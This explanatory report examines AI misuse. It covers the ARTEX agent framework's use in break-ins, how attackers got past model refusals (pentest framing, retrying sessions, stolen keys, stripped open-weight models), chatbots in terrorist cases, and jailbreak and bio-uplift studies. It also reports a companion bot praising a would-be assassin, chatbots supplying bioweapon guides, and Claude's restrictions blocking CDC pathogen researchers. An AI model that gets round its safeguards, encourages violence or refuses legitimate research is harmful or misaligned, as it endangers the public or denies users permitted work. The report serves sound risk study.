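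The program that has attracted the most attention is ARTEX, which a developer published in July 2026 for people testing the security of systems they own or have permission to test. The user gives it a target and a goal, and AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user has to connect it to one. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the developer withdrew the original on 8 October after reports of attacks, but copies and modified versions remain available.

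The security company Check Point identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports 10,848 services on 8,105 machines for ARTEX and similar programs combined. These counts show how far the software has spread, but some of the systems presumably belong to honest testers, so we can't use the counts to determine how many attackers there are.

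In an alert published on 13 November, the FBI linked ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing program, to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which hackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI also linked it to a break-in at a backup service that exposed more than 2,250 customers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, hackers in some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

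On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning that hackers had been using AI against government, law enforcement and other critical organisations worldwide since at least October, but it did not name the victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

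Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* relays a New York Times report about breaches of an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to carry them out. US agencies haven't publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

#### Did the attackers get around anything?

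The evidence that attackers used AI is unusually good in the case of ARTEX, because the FBI analysed attacker-controlled copies of the program and Check Point read the databases of ten badly configured copies. In other cases, investigators have to rely on clues. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, examined software from an earlier series of break-ins, it inferred that AI had helped write it partly because notes in the code merely repeated the names of functions. That is reasonable evidence of AI use, but it doesn't show whether a model had refused any requests.

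The FBI found that most of the attackers had connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially fast, cheap versions of DeepSeek. They chose these partly because the models showed no obvious safeguards when a request looked like a *penetration test*, an authorised attempt to break into a system to check its defences. Describing an attack as a penetration test got around a restriction only if the same models would have refused an openly criminal request. ARTEX presumably presents its work as security testing by default, so some attackers may not have had to write a false description themselves.

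Models clearly refused some attackers' requests. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the safeguards on older open-weight models are easy to overcome, and an attacker can start a new session and try again. Johnson reports that this worked well enough for many of the groups CrowdStrike tracks.

Buying access from an illegal reseller or using a stolen key gets around a provider's access rules. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an operation, discovered by Amazon, that used stolen AI keys to pay for a search for more keys. Stronger refusals would have made such an operation harder to run, and so would better protection of customers' keys.

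The autumn attacks are strong evidence that attackers used AI and sometimes circumvented its restrictions, but nobody has published how many jailbroke a model, used one with its restrictions removed, or simply asked an unmodified model.

#### Old attacks, many more targets

The NCSC stressed that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were not new, and that the AI agents' tools gave them "no new capability". But it also said there was an "uplift in capability" because the software works faster and more thoroughly than a person and costs little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

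Both statements can be true. Suppose one company in 100 has a forgotten password that would let a hacker in. A hacker who can check five companies a week by hand will find one about every 20 weeks. With software that checks 500 a week, the hacker will find about five every week. The hacker could have broken into any one of these companies without the software, but about 99% of the victims would have escaped that hacker. Other hackers might have found some of them eventually, so the true effect on the number of victims would be smaller.

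CrowdStrike's account of one Chinese group suggests that the real number of breaches can be large. According to The Vanguard USA, the group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

The UK's annual figures don't show a long climb in cyber incidents before the rise the NCSC reported in the autumn. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC handled 429 incidents and rated 204 of them nationally significant, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. For the following year, ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 337 incidents that needed the NCSC's support and 80 that were nationally significant. If the NCSC counted the same way both times, nationally significant incidents fell by more than half while hackers were quickly adopting AI. The second year ended just before the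 autumn rise, so the next annual count will be more informative.

These national totals also leave out most small break-ins, where cheap automation may matter most. If an attacker uses an AI agent to steal a small company's customer records, the company may never tell the NCSC, or know how the attacker got in.

The NCSC says that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, so potential victims can protect themselves even from attackers using downloaded models that no provider can monitor. But many of the weaknesses involved have existed for years, and some small companies probably won't fix them this winter.

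### A count of terrorist cases

The largest public claim about chat models and violence comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that also tests how models answer requests from would-be terrorists. By July 2026, its tracker listed more than 30 cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation linked them to more than 70 deaths.

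That criterion covers the first of the three tests and part of the third. It requires a real plot that the AI helped with in some way. Nobody needs to have undone a restriction, and the plot needn't have depended on the AI's help.

The figure of 70 is the number of people who died in attacks where AI played some part, so it is closer to an upper limit on the deaths that AI caused in those cases than to an estimate of them. For example, if a man who had already bought a gun asked a chatbot to plan his route and then killed ten people, all ten deaths could be included in the total, even though a map would have served him just as well.

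Chatbots are also becoming as ordinary as search engines. If half of all adults used one regularly, we would expect roughly half of attackers to do so too, even if chatbots gave them no advantage. Some would ask about their plans, as earlier attackers did with search engines. The tracker's count will therefore probably keep rising whether or not AI makes attacks more likely or more deadly.

### Three cases from police and court records

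On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot he had created on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In October 2023, a judge found that he had been psychotic at the time of the break-in and sentenced him to nine years.

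The chatbot acted as the supportive partner that the app was selling, and nobody presented this as a case of jailbreaking. It doesn't seem to have given him the idea, since prosecutors said he had earlier applied for military and police jobs to get close to the royal family. It may have strengthened his resolve, but a court can't easily separate that from the effect of his illness. The case fits counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter's worry that a chatbot's encouragement may matter more than the information it provides.

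On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

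As far as the Las Vegas sheriff knew, this was the first time someone in the US had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. The case clearly passes the first test. But police didn't describe a jailbreak, and a trained soldier could probably have found the same public information with a search engine, though ChatGPT may have saved him some time.

In May 2025, Guy Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring several other people. An FBI agent's affidavit says he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Officials didn't name the program publicly or say whether it had refused any of his questions, so we can't apply the second test.

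The affidavit also alleges that another man, Daniel Park, sent Bartkus large amounts of explosive material and stayed at his home for about two weeks. If that is true, Park's help was much more useful to Bartkus than a chatbot's. Park died in custody that June, before the evidence could be examined at trial.

In all three cases, either the person got help without any known jailbreak or there is too little public evidence to tell whether they used one. If the person in a pro-ISIS chat room did research a bomb with an "uncensored" AI, as they claimed, someone had probably undone the model's restrictions, but nobody has connected the claim to an attack.

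### Would terrorists want these tools?

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that AI offers terrorists greater efficiency but doesn't transform what they can do. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, easy to get, simple to use and adaptable. Many of the predicted AI threats are still hypothetical, based on worst-case scenarios rather than what terrorists have done.

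Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. It says that a model with its safeguards removed, running on someone's own computer, is close to ideal for a terrorist by the sceptics' own criteria, because it is cheap, simple and adaptable. It also needs no account, and no provider can read the conversations or cut the user off.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that terrorists will avoid AI because it is too exotic, but it is less convincing about the harm that would follow. Kitchen knives and cars are also cheap, simple and unmonitored, and attackers who use them hardly need advice. To show that models stripped of their restrictions change the threat, someone would have to find attackers who were held back by a lack of knowledge or planning ability and then got it from such a model.

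Users also face a trade-off between privacy and ability, because the most capable open-weight models won't run on a laptop. Someone who rents the hardware, or pays another person to run the model, leaves records of the payment and perhaps of the conversations. This obstacle will shrink as smaller models improve.

Efficiency may matter more to attackers who become radicalised alone than to established groups, which already have members who can translate propaganda, choose targets and pass on skills. Lone attackers have no one like this to ask, so modest help with each step could add up, as could regular encouragement. Tech Against Terrorism is most concerned about lone attackers. They are also harder to study, because there may be no one else who knew about the plan and can explain what the model contributed.

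### Why the known cases are a poor sample

AI companies can see only what happens on their own services, so their reports will nearly always be about hosted models, even if most serious criminals have moved to models with the restrictions removed. Banning more accounts may also drive people to models the company can't see, in which case its figures would improve but the danger would stay the same.

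Court cases provide late and incomplete evidence of misuse. Chail was sentenced almost two years after he entered the castle grounds. By then, ChatGPT had been public for about ten months and the technology had changed greatly. Trials under way at the end of 2026 may involve models that are now far behind the best available. Court records also omit people the police never charged, and a prosecutor who already has a confession and a weapon may see no need to investigate how a chatbot answered.

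The most successful misuses may be the hardest to find. A spy who goes undetected in a network for years gives investigators no reason to look for an AI model, and a careful attacker can delete a local model and its conversations. Even if investigators recover a conversation, the attacker may have deleted earlier refusals or used another model for the dangerous questions. Investigators can much more easily study a beginner who argues with a chatbot for hours and leaves the log on an unprotected server.

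These gaps mostly hide cases, so the known cases probably understate how many criminals use AI, and especially how many use stripped models. But reports can also overstate how much the AI helped. Police, security companies and newspapers all have reasons to mention AI, and a suspect's chatbot use can make headlines even if the answers were useless.

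## How much does an unrestricted model help someone plan a mass-casualty attack?

In experiments, chat models have helped novices a great deal with hard biology questions on a computer, but much less, if at all, with laboratory work. Attacks that kill hundreds of people are too rare to measure AI's effect by counting them, so researchers test parts of the problem instead. They have measured how good a jailbroken model's answers are, what information models will give someone who asks, and what people achieve with a model's help. Most of this research concerns biology.

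### Does a jailbreak spoil the answer?

A jailbroken model may comply and still give a bad answer. If someone hides a request in a cipher or a long story, the model has more to work out and may lose track of the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss of ability and defined it as a relative drop in accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

*B* is the model's accuracy without restrictions, and *J* is its accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. For example, a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters normally solved about 94% of a set of school maths problems. The researchers told it to refuse maths, then used a jailbreak in which a second AI model keeps rewording the request. When the jailbreak worked, the model was right only about 8% of the time, so the tax was (94 − 8) / 94, or 91%.

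The researchers used maths problems, whose answers can be checked, because few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are any good. They also made Llama models refuse biology questions with known answers. Anthropic had already trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse harmful requests, so to trigger those refusals they reworded maths problems to be about bombs and other alarming subjects, without changing the sums. Some jailbreaks got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. They used a matching set of problems about unicorns and magic potions to check that strange wording alone didn't cause the drop.

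The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when its restrictions are bypassed, varied enormously between methods and had no clear link to how often a method worked. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy very little, so a well-made stripped model may be almost as accurate as the original. Larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that more capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty hunters and professional red teams, on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Many of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and Opus models could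 read some that Haiku couldn't. With the automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

The two studies' findings on size may differ partly because they used different jailbreaks. A better model can decode a harder cipher, but it may not be able to recover a detail that another program garbled while rewording.

Even strong models lost ability on some tasks. Across all the Claude models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a longer task by itself, the loss averaged 40%. Planning an attack is probably more like that task than like answering test questions.

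Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and only with harmless questions. They still advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks to ruin a model's answers. That advice is fairly credible because it comes from Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbreaks did ruin answers.

### What models tell people who ask

Many models will help with some terrorist tasks without any jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that also tracks real plots, asked 27 models for such help and graded nearly 2,500 answers. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), written by the nonprofit's head, reports that 57% of the answers were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the material anyway. The testers asked each question once and did not press further after a refusal.

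Models complied 17% of the time when the testers said they wanted to cause harm, and 42% when the testers made the same requests but said they were researchers. Compliance also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but complying with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

The organisation also compared the answers with web search results. A program ran equivalent searches and collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and the testers graded the difference. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on.

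This is a better comparison than most refusal tests make, but the totals need careful reading. If every model got the same number of prompts, each got about 92, and a single bad answer would put a model among the 15. Two of the 27 were stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without them, the share of full refusals would have been about 61%.

Hadley treats all the figures as lower bounds because real users can keep trying. This is reasonable for how often models comply, but less clearly so for how much the answers would help, since nobody tried to use them. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

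Attackers succeed more often against most hosted models when they persist. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report from May, tested 15 hosted models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker adapted to each reply. The table gives attack success rates for five of them.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
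| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The prompts covered many kinds of forbidden content, including profanity and hate speech, and the models ran without the filters that finished products may have. Most categories included only about five conversational attacks per model, far too few to measure how well a model withholds information about weapons. The success rates also don't show whether the answers were correct.

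In July, the Wall Street Journal reported a more specific test, in which Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives success rates of 8% to 88% alongside that finding. Those numbers match the range in Cisco's general report from May, so they can't be treated as success rates for bioweapon queries. The five-turn result shows that the restrictions can fail quickly, but not that the information would have helped anyone build a weapon.

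Ordinary users have also got such information. A Journal investigation published on 25 July found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. But understanding a written guide is much easier than carrying it out.

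### Putting novices in a laboratory

Early trials only asked people to write plans. In the best known, the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chat model. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (*p* = 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which summarises these trials, notes that the models dated from summer 2023. Fifteen teams were also too few to detect anything except a very large effect.

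*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that makes cells glow green.

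The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

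The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial roughly represents the situation of someone who has already bypassed the classifiers on a hosted model. The models' refusal training was presumably still active, but the tasks themselves were harmless, so there was little for the models to refuse.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks (main result) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
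| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (*p* = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (*p* = 0.025) |
| Estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without. The interval around the main result is so wide that the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

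Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

The other results point to a modest effect. People with models grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined all five tasks. By their estimate, if 20 in 100 novices could do a typical task with the internet alone, about 28 could do it with a model, though the interval runs from 15 to 52.

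### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained much more in a trial that needed no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of difficult biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models.

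The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models. On a virology test, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts working without models scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores don't show that the novices were better virologists.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats Zhang and colleagues' statement that the novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That number is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Those odds were about four times as high with models (17:83 versus 5:95), but accuracy was only about 3.4 times as high (17% versus 5%), which is still a large gain.

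Models gave no advantage in one long virology exercise, where people scored 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone had the key scientific paper, and Zhang's team suspects that models would have helped mainly by finding it. The evidence is weak because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

Zhang and colleagues also say that 89.6% of the participants with models reported little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. These participants didn't indicate any difficulty in what they wrote, but they could include people who never met a refusal, so the figure doesn't show that nine in ten novices can jailbreak a model.

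The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, including writing programs for laboratory robots. A real robot running one model's programs assembled DNA with the expected sequences. A person with the right equipment may therefore avoid some of the handwork that Hong's novices failed at.

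Planning trials have also become larger and more careful since RAND's. Gupta's team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, had people with limited scientific training write plans for invented attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used an unreleased model and others ordinary internet searches. One group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day, so the researchers could measure help with starting a plan separately from help with improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

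The model sometimes gave instructions that the experts rated as highly as a specialist's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain only for radiological attacks. Tests that measure only the quality of a model's answers can therefore overstate how much it helps, because excellent instructions add little if people can write an equally good plan from what they find online.

The result also depends on what the researchers compare the model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, without laboratory work, that compared an early version of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3. That comparison is useful for judging marginal risk, but it would show no difference if both models gave a novice the same large amount of help.

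### Why good answers don't make a good experimenter

The questions in tests of biological knowledge are usually clear and use the right technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. The group with models started requesting materials sooner than the other group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

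Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two in five people with models never uploaded an image to one. Those who used models most were no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

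A long project can fail even when a model is excellent at part of it. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a model makes five of the steps certain, the chance roughly triples to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but the project is still more likely to fail than succeed.

A real attacker would face more steps than Hong's participants did. The trial gave them an equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would also have to avoid being caught. But an attacker might have longer than eight weeks and could look for a skilled partner.

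*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology could benefit more from a model than a novice, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. If that is right, trials on novices understate how much a model could help a disaffected biology student, although the student would also need less help.

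All these results go out of date quickly. When Hong's trial began, participants were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The results came out in February 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 four months later. People are also getting better at using chat models. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. The null result is therefore weak reassurance about the models available at the end of 2026, especially since computer-based tests suggest that models' knowledge is no longer the main obstacle.

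### How developers set their thresholds

Developers can't wait for a long laboratory trial of every model, so the largest developers set *risk thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that determine how they may release a model and with what safeguards. Gupta and colleagues find that these thresholds mostly concern how much a model would help a non-expert make and use a weapon. But companies define and test this differently, so their ratings are hard to compare.

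OpenAI rated GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 family "High" for biological and chemical risk and added safeguards, according to The Next Web. The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding worrying answers after its release. It also reports that executives had told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

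Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 partly because of its own trials, in which the model gave novices notable help with plans for acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. A trial that small can't measure the help precisely, but when a mistake could kill thousands of people, it makes sense for a company to add safeguards before it has proof. Amazon also used the results of its planning trial to decide on safeguards for the model it tested.

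Restrictions on AI models can hinder people working against disease. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak.

If an open-weight model crosses a threshold, the developer can't rely on safeguards outside the model, so the main options are to filter dangerous material out of the training data or not to publish the weights.
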